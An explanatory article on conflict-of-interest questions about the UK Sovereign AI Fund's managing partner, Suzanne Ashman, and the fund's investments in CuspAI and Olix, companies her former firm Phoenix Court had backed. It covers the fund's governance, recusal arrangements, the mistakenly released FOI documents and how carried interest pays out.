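# Conflict-of-interest questions over the UK Sovereign AI Fund's investments in CuspAI and Olix

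## The Sovereign AI Fund and who decides its investments

On 28 October 2026 The Citizens, a British non-profit journalism group, reported that two companies backed by the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund had received early investment from LocalGlobe, a London venture capital firm, when Suzanne Ashman, who now heads the fund, was a general partner there. The companies are CuspAI, which uses AI to discover new materials, and Olix, which designs AI chips. The report matters because the fund invests public money in individual private companies, which may benefit their earlier investors.

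The Citizens said it was not implying wrongdoing by anyone it named. Five weeks later, Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed*, for the news site The Nerve, that Ashman still holds financial interests in three companies the fund has backed. Judging either report requires knowing what the fund does, how start-ups raise money and who in government approves a deal.

### What the fund does

The Sovereign AI Fund, known as Sovereign AI, is a state venture capital fund for British AI companies. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched it on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a self-driving car company. In her speech, she tied the launch to keeping Britain among the top three countries for AI (Kendall, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). The fund's stated mission is to back founders to "start here, scale here, and win everywhere" (Sovereign AI, *From investment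 to sovereignty*, 2026). It responds to an old complaint that Britain produces good technology companies but too many of them have to raise their capital abroad.

The fund invests mainly by buying shares on terms a private investor would accept, and the taxpayer gains if the shares rise. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, contrasts the fund with the British Business Bank, the state's older development bank, which typically puts its venture money into funds whose private managers choose the companies. Sovereign AI chooses the companies itself, so officials' private holdings matter more than they would at an institution that only picks managers.

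The government launched the fund with £500 million, and that was still its size when it backed CuspAI and Olix. The Budget of 28 October 2026 then raised it to £640 million, the figure Williamson gives. The government said in a press release of 23 November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026), that the Chancellor had announced an additional £140 million for the fund at the Budget. Earlier accounts gave a smaller increase. The Treasury announced £60 million four days before the Budget, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Koopman (2026) gave the same figure in City AM on the day, in *Budget 2026*. The Treasury linked its £60 million to direct investment in companies, so the larger sum may also cover other spending, but this is a guess. Sovereign AI's home page now gives its size as "£600M+",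 which fits £640 million but not the £560 million that the smaller increase would produce.

A single investment is normally between £1 million and £10 million. The fund's current home page gives the £10 million maximum, as does the law firm Travers Smith. *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the same figure. The fund's own pages have also given a maximum of £20 million, possibly because the fund separately offers awards and contracts of up to £10 million, and a company that received the maximum of both would get £20 million.

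The fund offers companies computing time as well as money. Each company can apply for up to 1 million GPU hours on the country's largest AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI at Bristol. A GPU is a chip used to train AI models, and a million hours is roughly what 114 of them provide running nonstop for a year. In June the fund announced in Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it had received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours. The computing time can also lead to an investment. At the launch, the fund awarded time to six start-ups and in return took a right of first refusal on future investment in some of them, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"*.

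Portfolio companies also get fast-tracked visas for foreign hires and help in selling to government. Travers Smith notes that when a government buys early from a start-up, it signals the company's quality to other investors. The state's support can therefore be worth much more to a company than the money invested.

### How a start-up raises money

A young technology company usually spends more than it earns for years, and it covers the gap by selling new shares in a series of rounds. Seed investment comes at the start, when the company may have little more than a team and an idea. Later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on, and the sums tend to grow as the risk falls.

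Suppose a seed investor pays £2 million for 20 per cent of a new company, valuing it at £10 million. Two years later the company has a working product, and new investors pay £50 million for 25 per cent of it, valuing it at £200 million. The company issues new shares to them, so the seed investor's stake shrinks from 20 per cent to 15. That stake is now worth £30 million on paper, fifteen times what the investor paid. The investor can turn the gain into cash only by selling the shares, and loses it if the company fails.

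An early backer has a direct stake in whether later investors invest and what price they pay. Tech.eu reported that at its launch the Sovereign AI Fund was usually investing £5 million to £10 million in seed and Series A rounds. Its first equity investment was in Callosum, a London company that makes software for matching AI tasks to suitable chips. Callosum later closed a $100 million seed round led by the venture firm Atomico. UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to 'redefine how humanity computes'* (2026) ranks the round among the largest seed rounds ever raised by a UK company.

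The fund has since invested in much later rounds. In July it joined CuspAI's $450 million Series B (Sovereign AI, 2026). In November it joined private investors such as CapitalG and Lightspeed in a Series C of more than £500 million for the chip designer Fractile, at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). An investment at the fund's usual maximum would have made up no more than 2 per cent of Fractile's round. The fund supplies little of the money in deals of that size, so any influence it has on the price or on other investors must come mostly from its association with the government.

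Venture firms raise most of their money from outside investors and invest it for them. A general partner is a person or firm that manages a venture fund and chooses its investments. General partners usually receive a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest, and can continue to receive it after they leave.

### Who runs it

Ashman worked at LocalGlobe and its sister fund Latitude from February 2016 to February 2026, most recently as a general partner at both. LocalGlobe invests at the seed stage or earlier, while Latitude is a growth fund that invests in more mature companies, according to SXSW London's *Suzanne Ashman*. Both belong to the investment group Phoenix Court. When Sovereign AI (2026) announced her arrival as managing partner in May 2026, it called her one of the most respected venture investors in the country and cited her work with companies "from Tessian to Open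 Cosmos". She is a civil servant in the new post.

The appointment drew attention early, largely because she is married to Euan Blair, the eldest son of former prime minister Tony Blair. By 13 May a parliamentarian had submitted a written question about possible conflicts of interest, which mentioned both her career in venture capital and her personal connections. Reporting in the autumn added detail to these questions.

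Sovereign AI's *The Investment Team* lists three colleagues alongside Ashman. James Wise, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton Capital, chairs the fund. Joséphine Kant, formerly of the American start-up investor Y Combinator, is investment partner, and Will Bushby is an investor. Wise and Kant were leading the fund at its April launch, when it announced its investment in Callosum. Ashman took over after that, but before the fund invested in CuspAI.

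At the launch, Wise sought to show that a government fund could move quickly, describing how he met a company's founders on a Monday, did the checks on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday. That pace is normal in venture capital but unusual in Whitehall, and it depends on people who already know the market. The fund therefore looked for such people when it recruited. In its advertisement for Ashman's job, Sovereign AI's *Managing Partner*, it asked for a strong network and significant experience in investment firms, AI laboratories or start-ups, "ideally in senior roles such as investor or partner". Almost anyone with that background will have former colleagues, and often earlier investments, among the companies seeking money from the fund.

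### Who approves a deal

Two written answers to Parliament, both of 22 May 2026, set out the chain of decision. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave them both. In the reply to the question about Ashman, Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, described most of the structure. In the other, Narayan (2026) dealt with how the fund approves individual investments. Put together, they give this division of labour:

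- Ministers set the fund's mission, its budget and its appetite for risk, and they answer to Parliament for it.
- The Sovereign AI Strategy Board oversees the programme as a whole.
- British Technology Investments (BTI), a company that the government owns, makes the equity investments. Its board reviews the fund's performance and may decide exceptional cases itself.
- The Investment Committee takes "the vast majority" of individual decisions, under authority that the BTI board delegates to it up to a set limit. It reports every month to the BTI board and also reports to the Strategy Board.

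BTI predates the Sovereign AI Fund. According to its government directory entry, *British Technology Investments Ltd*, it invests in advanced technology firms through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a separate state fund for technologies with security uses. Narayan did not say what the committee's limit is or what makes a case exceptional. The Sovereign AI Fund's investments rarely exceed £10 million, so in practice the committee decides nearly all of them.

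Narayan wrote in one answer that the managing partner chairs the committee, and in the other called it "independent" without defining the word. He probably meant independent of ministers, since he had been asked what part they would play in approving investments and gave them none. He can hardly have meant independent of the fund's management, because the managing partner heads it. The committee could still be independent in a stronger sense if most of its members came from outside the fund, but neither answer lists them.

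The titles could also cause confusion, because Wise chairs the fund and Ashman chairs the committee. The parliamentary question was specifically about the role of the fund's chair in approving investments, and Narayan described no such role in the reply.

The managing partner also influences investments before they reach the committee she chairs. Under the job advertisement, she defines the investment strategy, designs the process for checking companies and leads the "sourcing, evaluation and execution of deals". Her remit therefore covers the earlier decisions about which fields to search, which companies to meet and which of them to take further.

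In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT, the department in these answers, with the Department for Business and Trade and returned its digital brief to the culture department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported. The government first shortened the name of the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade to DBIST, then changed it to BIST within a week, according to its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), though The Nerve still uses DBIST. Narayan became AI minister and moved to the Cabinet Office, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* records. Holding the government to account for the fund now means dealing with two departments. The Cabinet Office has led on announcing the fund's investments since the merger, while the new department handled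 The Nerve's request for information about Ashman's interests.

### Conflicts of interest and recusal

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence an official's public decisions, or that people could reasonably see as influencing them. The clearest example is owning shares in a company that wants public money, but a friendship or a continuing claim on a former employer's profits can also count. People who move from business into government very often have conflicts, and having one does not mean that an official has done anything wrong. An official may hold an interest in a company without having taken part in any decision about it. If she did take part, whether she acted improperly would depend on what she knew, what she had declared and what her superiors had allowed.

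The government relies here on recusal, a common remedy in which the official stands aside from the decision and leaves it to others. Narayan told Parliament that the managing partner stands aside from decisions that may touch on "any real or perceived conflicts" with her personal or financial interests, and that she had agreed the arrangements with the permanent secretary of DSIT, the department's most senior civil servant. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) gives the same assurance in nearly the same words. Neither statement names the companies concerned or the person who chairs the Investment Committee when Ashman recuses herself.

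## What the investigations of October and December 2026 found

The Citizens published its report on the day of the Budget that enlarged the fund. Its main finding combined facts that were already public. The government had announced its investments in CuspAI and Olix over the summer, and LocalGlobe's published investment history showed that the firm had put seed money into both while Ashman was a general partner there. The Citizens also drew on an official reply to a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (an FOI request).

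A former general partner does not necessarily have a conflict of interest. She might have given up her share of the profits when she left, keeping only ties to old colleagues and acquaintances. The Citizens asked the department whether Ashman had kept any financial interest in the companies, but the department did not answer. The Citizens had therefore established a past professional link but not whether she still had a financial interest, which is consistent with its statement that it implied no wrongdoing.

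The fund had already attracted scrutiny on other grounds. In July, Darling (2026) reported in *Who owns the future?*, based on FOI replies, that more than a third of the companies the fund backed were American-owned. In Parliament, a second written question about Ashman, following the one of 13 May, concerned how she had been appointed. Narayan replied on 5 June that she had been selected through a three-month competition with more than 60 candidates, in which ministers had no say. The fund announced its investments in CuspAI and Olix only after that exchange, so no MP could yet have asked about those two companies by name.

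### CuspAI

CuspAI, based in Cambridge, builds AI models that design new materials. Researchers have traditionally found materials by trial and error, which can take years or decades. CuspAI speeds up the search by using generative models to propose materials that might have the properties a customer wants, and another model to predict how each candidate would behave. Sovereign AI lists batteries, semiconductors, carbon capture and the removal of PFAS (long-lasting pollutants) from water among the possible uses. The founders are Chad Edwards, a chemist who previously led the commercial side of Cambridge Quantum, and Max Welling, a professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam.

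CuspAI raised its $30 million seed round in June 2024. Hoxton Ventures led the round, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on US$30 Million Seed Fundraising of CuspAI* (2024). *CuspAI raised $30 million seed round led by Hoxton Ventures* (2024), from the deal database Nordic9, lists LocalGlobe as one of twelve investors but does not show how much each invested.

In September 2025, Svennerstål-Hawkins (2025) announced in *Our investment in CuspAI* that Phoenix Court was investing again, this time through its growth fund, Latitude. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and the American venture firm NEA led the round of more than $100 million. Ashman was then still a general partner at both LocalGlobe and Latitude, so Phoenix Court had backed CuspAI at least twice during her time there.

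In July 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund joined CuspAI's next round, a $450 million Series B that reportedly valued the company at $2.6 billion. Williamson reports that Phoenix Court also invested in that round. This is plausible, since Phoenix Court had already invested in CuspAI twice, but The Nerve is the only source for it. The Sovereign AI Fund did not list the other investors when it announced the deal.

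### Olix

Olix designs chips for inference, the stage at which a trained AI model answers requests. James Dacombe founded the company in 2024, and it has offices in London and Bristol. It plans to make a family of chips that each specialise in one part of inference. Sovereign AI (2026) said in its announcement of the investment that Olix is also designing the software that coordinates the chips, as well as the connections between them, which it called unusual for an AI hardware company.

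Phoenix Court lists Olix as a holding of both LocalGlobe and Latitude. Williamson dates the first investment to 2024, which would put it within months of the company's founding. By February 2026, the month Ashman left Phoenix Court, Olix had raised $220 million at a valuation of just over $1 billion in a round led by Hummingbird Ventures, according to Cooley, the law firm that advised Olix on the deal (*OLIX Raises $220 Million in Financing*, 2026).

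Less than six months later, investors valued Olix at about three times as much. It raised a further $312 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion, according to Cooley's *OLIX Raises $312 Million at a $3.3 Billion Valuation* (2026). The new investors included the chip designer Arm and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. Cooley also names six existing investors that increased their commitments, including Phoenix Court. The Nerve's account of the August round therefore has support from Olix's own lawyers, unlike its account of CuspAI's July round.

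The government announced its part in the deal on Monday 3 August, in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). Olix was the fifth company the fund had bought shares in. The press release still described the fundraising as announced "today (Thursday 30 July)", so officials had probably planned to publish it a few days earlier. If so, the fund had settled the investment by the end of July, and its decisions on CuspAI and Olix may have been only weeks apart.

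The government's two announcements did not include the size of its stake in either company. If the fund kept to its usual maximum of £10 million, it supplied about 3 per cent of CuspAI's round and 4 per cent of Olix's. But the state and Phoenix Court invested in Olix in the same round, and if The Nerve is right, they did the same at CuspAI.

All of this was easy to find before October. On 3 August the Cabinet Office said that the state was backing Olix, and Cooley said that Phoenix Court was too. The fund's announcement of Ashman's appointment mentioned her decade at LocalGlobe and Latitude. But the government did not mention Phoenix Court when it announced either investment, and The Citizens connected these public facts.

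On 23 September, Phoenix Court announced that the state-owned British Business Bank had committed £50 million to it, so public money now reaches Phoenix Court's companies by two routes. Ashman does not run the bank, and neither investigation depends on the commitment.

### The documents sent by mistake

The Nerve accidentally obtained an answer to the question the department had left open. In October it sent an FOI request asking whether Ashman had any investments in AI companies. The department replied that the request would exceed the FOI cost limit and that it could not provide any information, but it attached several documents about her financial interests to the same email. It later asked The Nerve to delete the email and its attachments.

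The department sent the documents itself, although The Nerve calls them leaked. Williamson says that the site consulted MPs and experts before publishing, left out personally sensitive information and judged that her interests in companies receiving public money were a matter of public interest. No other outlet has reported on the documents, but the department's request to delete them is good evidence that they are genuine, because it would have had little reason to ask otherwise.

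The most important document is Ashman's conflict-of-interest statement, dated 10 November 2026. It records that she holds carried interest in 17 "fund vehicles" set up by LocalGlobe and Latitude. A fund vehicle is a legal entity, usually a partnership, that holds shares for a fund's investors. Venture firms normally set up at least one for each fund they raise, and sometimes several, so a general partner who stays for ten years can end up with interests in many of them. Ashman says in the statement that the value of her funds "depends on the performance of the underlying portfolios", and that she maintains professional relationships with former colleagues and with the founders of companies they backed.

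The Nerve used filings at Companies House, the public register of British companies, to establish that three of the 17 interests relate to Phoenix Court's investments in CuspAI and Olix. Anyone can check the two companies' filings, but outsiders cannot check that Ashman has a share in the profits of those particular vehicles, which so far only The Nerve has shown.

LocalGlobe and Latitude have each invested in both CuspAI and Olix. If each vehicle held shares in only one company, they would need four vehicles rather than three, so one of the three may hold shares in both. A likely candidate is whichever LocalGlobe fund was making seed investments in 2024, but this is a guess.

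The other 14 interests matter more for the fund's future decisions. Phoenix Court's portfolio had 109 companies in May, according to *Crystallising Our Future* (Klein, 2026). Some of these companies work on AI and could apply to the Sovereign AI Fund, if they have not already.

Ashman invested in the third company herself, so she has a direct interest in how it performs. Her interest in CuspAI and Olix is indirect, because carried interest depends on how a whole fund performs. The number of investment vehicles gives little indication of what any of the three interests might be worth.

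The Nerve also reports that while Ashman was at LocalGlobe, the firm invested in Multiverse, the training company her husband founded, and that Multiverse has won more than £21 million in government contracts. Those contracts are payments for services, not investments by the Sovereign AI Fund, and they do not bear on how the fund came to back CuspAI or Olix.

Ashman's November statement dates from six months after her appointment, more than three months after the Olix deal and 13 days after The Citizens published. But she must have declared something by 22 May, because Narayan told Parliament that day that the permanent secretary had already discussed and agreed the arrangements for Ashman's conflicts. The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion that she declared her interests only once journalists had begun asking. The November statement could be an update or a routine renewal.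 It is not known what she had declared before July, or in how much detail.

Ashman's interests in July are much easier to establish. A venture firm grants carried interest to the people who work for it, and she had left in February, so she almost certainly had the same claims on the funds' profits when the state invested in CuspAI and Olix as she had in November, unless the terms changed in between. The documents are also evidence that she disclosed these interests to the department, so the complaint that follows from The Nerve's report is that the public did not know about them.

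### Who took part in the decisions

The Investment Committee, which Ashman chairs, probably made the decisions to invest in both companies, but no published record shows who took part. Under the arrangements Narayan described, Ashman should have stood aside. Neither investigation showed that she failed to, but the government has published no minutes, attendance list or note of recusal to confirm that she did.

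Joséphine Kant is the official quoted for the fund in both announcements, and in the Olix release she recalls her first meeting with Dacombe. This suggests that Kant handled the relationship with Olix, as one would expect if Ashman had recused herself. But Kant was the fund's head of ventures and might have been the natural person to quote in any case, and a quotation in a press release is poor evidence of who was in the room when the committee voted.

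The fund did not need Ashman to find these companies. In February, three months before she arrived, Olix had raised one of the largest Series A rounds in British history, and CuspAI's shareholders included Temasek and Nvidia's venture arm. Any fund looking for British AI companies would have known of both. Her connections are therefore less likely to have brought them to the fund's attention, but this does not settle whether she later expressed a view on them.

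The same uncertainty applies to LocalGlobe's original investments. On its page about CuspAI, Phoenix Court names Julia Svennerstål-Hawkins and Mish Mashkautsan as the team members responsible, and on its page about Olix it names Saul Klein, the firm's co-founder and chair. Ashman isn't listed on either page, but these versions date from May and June 2026, after she had left, so the firm could have removed her name. Svennerstål-Hawkins's post is better evidence for CuspAI, because she wrote about it as her own investment while Ashman was still at the firm. Colleagues probably led both deals. However, general partners often decide on investments together, and The Citizens found only that Ashman was a general partner at the time.

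### Timeline

In the table below, "documented" means an official source, one of the companies or investors, or a professional adviser to a deal has put the fact on record. "One outlet" means the only source is a single news report.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Ashman joins LocalGlobe and Latitude. | Documented |
| June 2024 | CuspAI raises a $30 million seed round, and LocalGlobe takes part. | Documented |
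| 2024 | LocalGlobe first invests in Olix. | Investment documented; year from press reports |
| September 2025 | Latitude joins CuspAI's round of more than $100 million. | Documented |
| February 2026 | Olix raises $220 million at just over $1 billion. Ashman leaves LocalGlobe and Latitude. | Documented |
| 16 April 2026 | The government launches the Sovereign AI Fund. Kendall says it will name a managing partner "very soon". | Documented |
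| May 2026 | Sovereign AI announces Ashman's appointment. Its page on her conflicts of interest also bears this date. | Documented |
| 22 May 2026 | Narayan tells Parliament that she stands aside where she has a conflict. | Documented |
| July 2026 | The fund joins CuspAI's $450 million Series B. | Documented |
| July 2026 | Phoenix Court invests in the same CuspAI round. | One outlet (The Nerve) |
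| 3 August 2026 | The government announces its investment in Olix, in a $312 million round that Phoenix Court also joins. | Documented |
| Summer 2026 | Officials approve the two investments. | Names of those who took part unknown |
| 23 September 2026 | Phoenix Court announces £50 million from the British Business Bank. | Documented |
| October 2026 | The Nerve sends its FOI request. | One outlet (The Nerve) |
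| 28 October 2026 | The Citizens reports LocalGlobe's early investments in CuspAI and Olix. | Investments documented |
| 10 November 2026 | Ashman's conflict-of-interest statement records carried interest in 17 fund vehicles. | One outlet (The Nerve), from official documents |
| 4 December 2026 | The Nerve reports that she holds interests in three companies the fund has backed. | One outlet (The Nerve), from official documents and company filings |

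## The government's case for recusal and its critics' case against

LocalGlobe's early investments in CuspAI and Olix are public record. The dispute is over whether the government has adequate safeguards for an official with Ashman's career and financial interests. Ministers made their defence in May, before the fund had backed either company, so it is a general assurance about how she would work rather than a reply to what journalists later found.

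### How the government defends the appointment

Siân Berry, the Green MP for Brighton Pavilion, drew most of this defence out of the government. On 22 May Narayan answered seven written questions from her about the fund, and four of them concerned the appointment. Berry asked:

- what the department had done to ensure an open competition on merit, free of the influence of connections such as "those linked to former senior political figures"
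- what assessment it had made of Ashman's possible conflicts of interest, given her career in venture capital and her personal connections
- what powers the head of the fund would have, and how ministers and Parliament would hold that person to account
- whether the recruitment had followed the Governance Code on Public Appointments.

Her other questions were about value for money, the approval of investments and whether the fund would back only companies that obey copyright law.

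Narayan gave an identical reply to all four questions about the appointment, saying that Ashman had been the strongest candidate on merit in a five-stage competition lasting three months. Sovereign AI adds that the interviewers included members of the fund's own team, other civil servants and industry experts from outside government, and that it held numerous reference calls with former colleagues. With several groups involved, one well-placed friend would struggle to fix the competition. The process offers less protection against conflicts of interest, because the people best able to judge a venture investor mostly work in the same business, and some may hold investments alongside Ashman's. Sovereign AI did not name the outside experts.

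Narayan also wrote that this was a civil service appointment, in which ministers took no part and had no say over the outcome. That probably explains why he did not mention the Governance Code, which covers appointments that ministers make to public bodies. It is also the government's answer to any suspicion that Ashman's marriage into the Blair family helped her. A Sky News headline from May, *Ministers consider making Blair's daughter-in-law head of UK Sovereign AI fund* (Kleinman, 2026), presented the choice as one for ministers. But journalists often write "ministers" when they mean the government as a whole, and a headline is weak evidence against a statement to Parliament, which Narayan would have had to correct if it were false.

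The government's best argument for recusal is that the permanent secretary had to agree to Ashman's terms, so she did not set them herself. Narayan called this standard practice, and the government has used it elsewhere. In September, the science minister, McDonald (2026), defended similar terms for Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist who had taken a job at the AI company Anthropic while chairing the state research agency ARIA.

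The government also presents the fund's independence as a safeguard. At the launch, Kendall promised that the Investment Committee would choose companies "free from political interference". A minister who has no vote on a deal will find it harder to steer money to a friend or a marginal constituency. But ministers are also badly placed to notice a conflict among the professionals who decide, which is why Berry's question about accountability matters. Narayan set out the fund's reporting lines in reply, but he did not say whether the committee's monthly reports record who recused themselves.

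### The argument from expertise

Supporters of the fund also argue that a state that buys shares in start-ups needs people who know the market. Kendall complained at the launch that too many government decisions fall to people who "may not have the right experience", and said the fund would be different. Travers Smith opened its briefing on the fund by saying that an investment team's judgement and experience are the key to success whatever its strategy. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* notes that the fund has "credentialed people at its helm".

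When Sovereign AI advertised Ashman's job, it asked for a proven record in "deep tech investment" but did not mention the conflicts of interest that usually come with such a record.

These statements do not defend Ashman's ties to particular companies, and no minister appears to have done so in public. The rest of the argument here is a reconstruction. Venture investors build their reputations by backing good companies early, so those with the best records will have ties to more of the country's promising start-ups. A rule against such ties would therefore exclude the strongest candidates first. It would also be hard to apply to Ashman alone. Anglofuturism's *James Wise*, a summary of a podcast interview with the fund's chair, says an early fund of his invested in Revolut, GoCardless and Depop.

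Recusal lets the fund keep its managing partner and still invest in companies her old firm had backed. If the fund had instead refused to back any such company, it would have had to turn away CuspAI and Olix, and perhaps many others in Phoenix Court's portfolio, because of who was running it. That would be hard on the founders, and taxpayers could miss out on some good investments.

A similar argument, also a reconstruction, applies to the rounds the fund shared with Phoenix Court. One of the value-for-money tests Narayan gave Berry is whether the fund succeeds in "mobilising private capital". A fund with that aim is supposed to invest alongside private venture firms, and early backers of a successful start-up often invest again in its later rounds. Phoenix Court's presence in the same rounds is therefore roughly what one would expect even if Ashman had never worked there.

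The argument from expertise is a stronger defence of Ashman's experience than of her financial interests, because she would keep her judgement and contacts if she gave up her carried interest. Recusal also reduces the benefit of hiring her, since she has to stay out of decisions about the companies she may know best.

### Three different complaints

Critics complain that Ashman's connections may have helped her get the job, that she has kept financial interests in companies the fund backs, and that the department withheld those interests from the public. People on both sides tend to treat these complaints as one. The Nerve described her in a single headline as Tony Blair's daughter-in-law and as someone who stands to profit from three start-ups. Berry asked about Ashman's career and personal connections in a single question, and Narayan gave the same answer to four different questions. But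 each complaint needs its own evidence and calls for a different remedy.

Berry questioned the appointment but made no accusation. Her concern is reasonable even if nobody intervened on Ashman's behalf, because a Labour government created the fund, Ashman belongs to one of the best-known families in Labour politics, and the public has only the government's word that the competition was fair. The obvious remedy would be to publish more about the selection or have an outside body review it. No published evidence shows that the competition was unfair. Even a fair competition would not settle the questions about Ashman's investments, because the best candidate can still have a serious conflict of interest.

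Some critics object to Ashman's retained interests because, as Williamson puts it most plainly, she "stands to profit personally" from start-ups in which the fund has invested. Their objection doesn't depend on her having influenced any decision. An official with a stake in companies that seek money from her fund has a reason to favour them, and outsiders cannot see whether she does. These critics consider that reason enough to end the arrangement.

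Motive matters more in venture capital than in most public spending, because honest investors also lose money on many of their companies. In *24 Months*, an essay she wrote as technology secretary, Kendall warned that some of the fund's bets would fail and said the government would "continue to back the team" when they did. That is a sensible attitude to risk. But because some losses are expected, the public could learn very little about favouritism from a few bad investments, so confidence in the fund has to rest on how it makes decisions.

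The remedy for a retained interest is divestment or a change of role. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the possibility of a change of role for Clifford in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), where she asked whether a conflict could ever be "too significant to be managed through recusal".

The critics fault the department more than Ashman for the secrecy. The Citizens wanted to know how the fund manages conflicts like hers, but the department gave neither The Citizens nor The Nerve a proper answer about her interests. Narayan gave Parliament an assurance, but Parliament could not check it.

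DSIT has faced this complaint before. Democracy for Sale reported in *Revealed: Starmer AI advisor has financial interests in almost 500 tech firms* that the department had refused to publish a full list of Clifford's interests when he was advising the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI. The site later obtained the list through an FOI request. George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption criticised the department for withholding hundreds of declared interests from public scrutiny. His criticism was about Clifford, but it also applies to Ashman, because an official can declare all her interests to her superiors without the public learning what they are.

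The government could reply that civil servants can reasonably expect some privacy about their finances, and that good candidates from business might not apply if they had to publish theirs. This too is a reconstruction, though the department's request that The Nerve delete the documents fits that view. The argument is weaker for withholding the names of companies that receive public money than for withholding the value of anyone's holdings, and a department could publish the names alone.

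Someone could think that Ashman was the best candidate and that recusal is an adequate safeguard, and still believe the department should have named the companies.

### The four points in dispute

The government and its critics disagree about how much Ashman could gain and how, whether recusal is enough, whether the department disclosed enough, and whether CuspAI and Olix fit the fund's purpose. Better evidence on any of these points would require at least one side to revise its position.

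The government treats Ashman's interests as a normal consequence of a career in venture capital, while The Nerve treats them as a personal stake in companies that her fund supports. Any carried interest she receives would come out of the profits on Phoenix Court's investments, not out of the taxpayer's shares. The seriousness of the conflict depends on how large her share is and whether the state's backing makes it more valuable. If her likely gain is trivial, the critics would have to accept that the conflict was mostly one of appearance, but a large gain would make it hard for ministers to keep calling the arrangements standard practice, especially if the state's support had helped to produce it. Her direct investment in the third company is a separate issue that also needs to be addressed.

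A proper record of the decisions on CuspAI and Olix could settle much of the argument about recusal. If it showed that Ashman had stood aside from the first meeting onwards, her critics would have to concede that the safeguard had worked in these two cases, though they could still object to relying on it for years to come. If she had stood aside only from the final vote, the government would have to admit that its assurance to Parliament covered less than it seemed to. If she had taken a full part, that assurance would have failed, but this alone would not show that she had acted improperly.

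Ashman had to declare her interests to the department, which may or may not have had to publish them. If she declared everything on time, critics have no complaint against her over disclosure. If the rules let the department keep the details private, their objection is to the rules. If the rules required publication, the government would have to concede that the department had failed, however careful Ashman had been.

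Whether the companies fit the fund's purpose bears on the conflict-of-interest question, because if a company is an obvious choice for the fund, nobody needs a private interest to explain its selection. The government presents both companies as British successes. Sovereign AI stressed that CuspAI was founded and has its headquarters in Cambridge, and the Cabinet Office called Olix one of Britain's newest unicorns, meaning start-ups worth more than $1 billion. In her essay, Kendall had already named Olix among Britain's world-leading companies.

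The fund's defenders do not entirely agree on what sovereignty requires. Kendall wrote that Britain needs companies that "answer to Britain". Wise told Anglofuturism that sovereignty means having "enough power to mean no one can turn you off", which a country could achieve with help from foreign-owned companies. Darling's finding that more than a third of the companies the fund backed were American-owned is therefore a bigger problem for Kendall's view than for Wise's.

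If CuspAI and Olix clearly meet the fund's aims, critics would have to concede that both investments have a good ordinary explanation. If the companies don't meet those aims, the government would have to better explain why it put public money into them. Critics would still have to show that Ashman's interests played a part in the decision, because a fund can choose badly without favouring anyone.

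## What the managing partner could gain from the fund's investments

Ashman's carried interest in CuspAI and Olix could be worth millions of pounds or nothing, depending on her private agreements with Phoenix Court and on how the two young companies perform over the next decade. But venture funds tend to use similar terms, so it is possible to estimate how much of a gain would reach a former partner and how much the state's support could add to it. The holdings and percentages in the examples below are illustrative, because her terms are not public.

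### How carried interest pays out

When a venture fund sells its shares in a company, it pays out the cash in a set order called a waterfall. The fund's outside investors, such as pension funds and wealthy families, typically first get back the capital they put in, and then a minimum return on it, known as a preferred return or hurdle (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, *Venture Capital 2025*, 2025). The managers then take their share of the profit, which Holloway's *Appendix B* puts at 20 to 30 per cent, usually 20. The partners divide that share among themselves, not always equally.

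If a fund raises £100 million and has £300 million to pay out ten years later, the investors get their £100 million back, which leaves a profit of £200 million. The managers' 20 per cent share of that profit is £40 million, and a partner entitled to a tenth of their share receives £4 million.

A hurdle can sharply reduce what the managers receive. At 8 per cent a year, compounded over ten years, the investors would have to receive about £216 million before the managers received anything. The managers' 20 per cent of the remaining £84 million would be about £17 million. Some agreements then let the managers catch up until they have 20 per cent of the whole profit, so the hurdle delays their money without reducing it. PitchGrade gives an 8 per cent hurdle as the norm for most funds, but Carta's *Carried interest* describes hurdles as uncommon in venture funds and more typical of private equity.

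The managers' share also depends on the fund's losses. If CuspAI returned £100 million to a £100 million fund and every other company in it went bust, the managers would get nothing, because the investors would only have their money back. But once the fund has repaid its investors, the managers receive 20p of every further pound, whichever company it comes from.

Not every vehicle works like this. Cooley cautions in a primer on carried interest that terms differ for co-investment funds and for special-purpose vehicles set up for a single deal. The 17 "fund vehicles" in which Ashman reportedly holds carried interest could include some of these. If one of them held only Olix, failures of other investments would not reduce her payment from it, and her interest would be much closer to owning part of Olix herself.

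### What a partner keeps on leaving

Carried interest often vests, meaning a partner earns the right to it gradually, which Carta compares to how employees earn stock options. According to VCBeast, a website about the venture industry, a partner's share in each fund usually vests over three to four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. VCBeast is not a strong source for London practice, and a firm can agree more generous terms with a partner.

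Ashman spent ten years at Phoenix Court, so she had probably earned her full share in its older funds, but she may have less in the newer ones. If the LocalGlobe fund that backed CuspAI began in early 2024 and her share vested evenly over four years, she would have earned about half of it by the time she left in February 2026. She may therefore have kept a smaller fraction of her original interests in CuspAI and Olix than of those in older investments.

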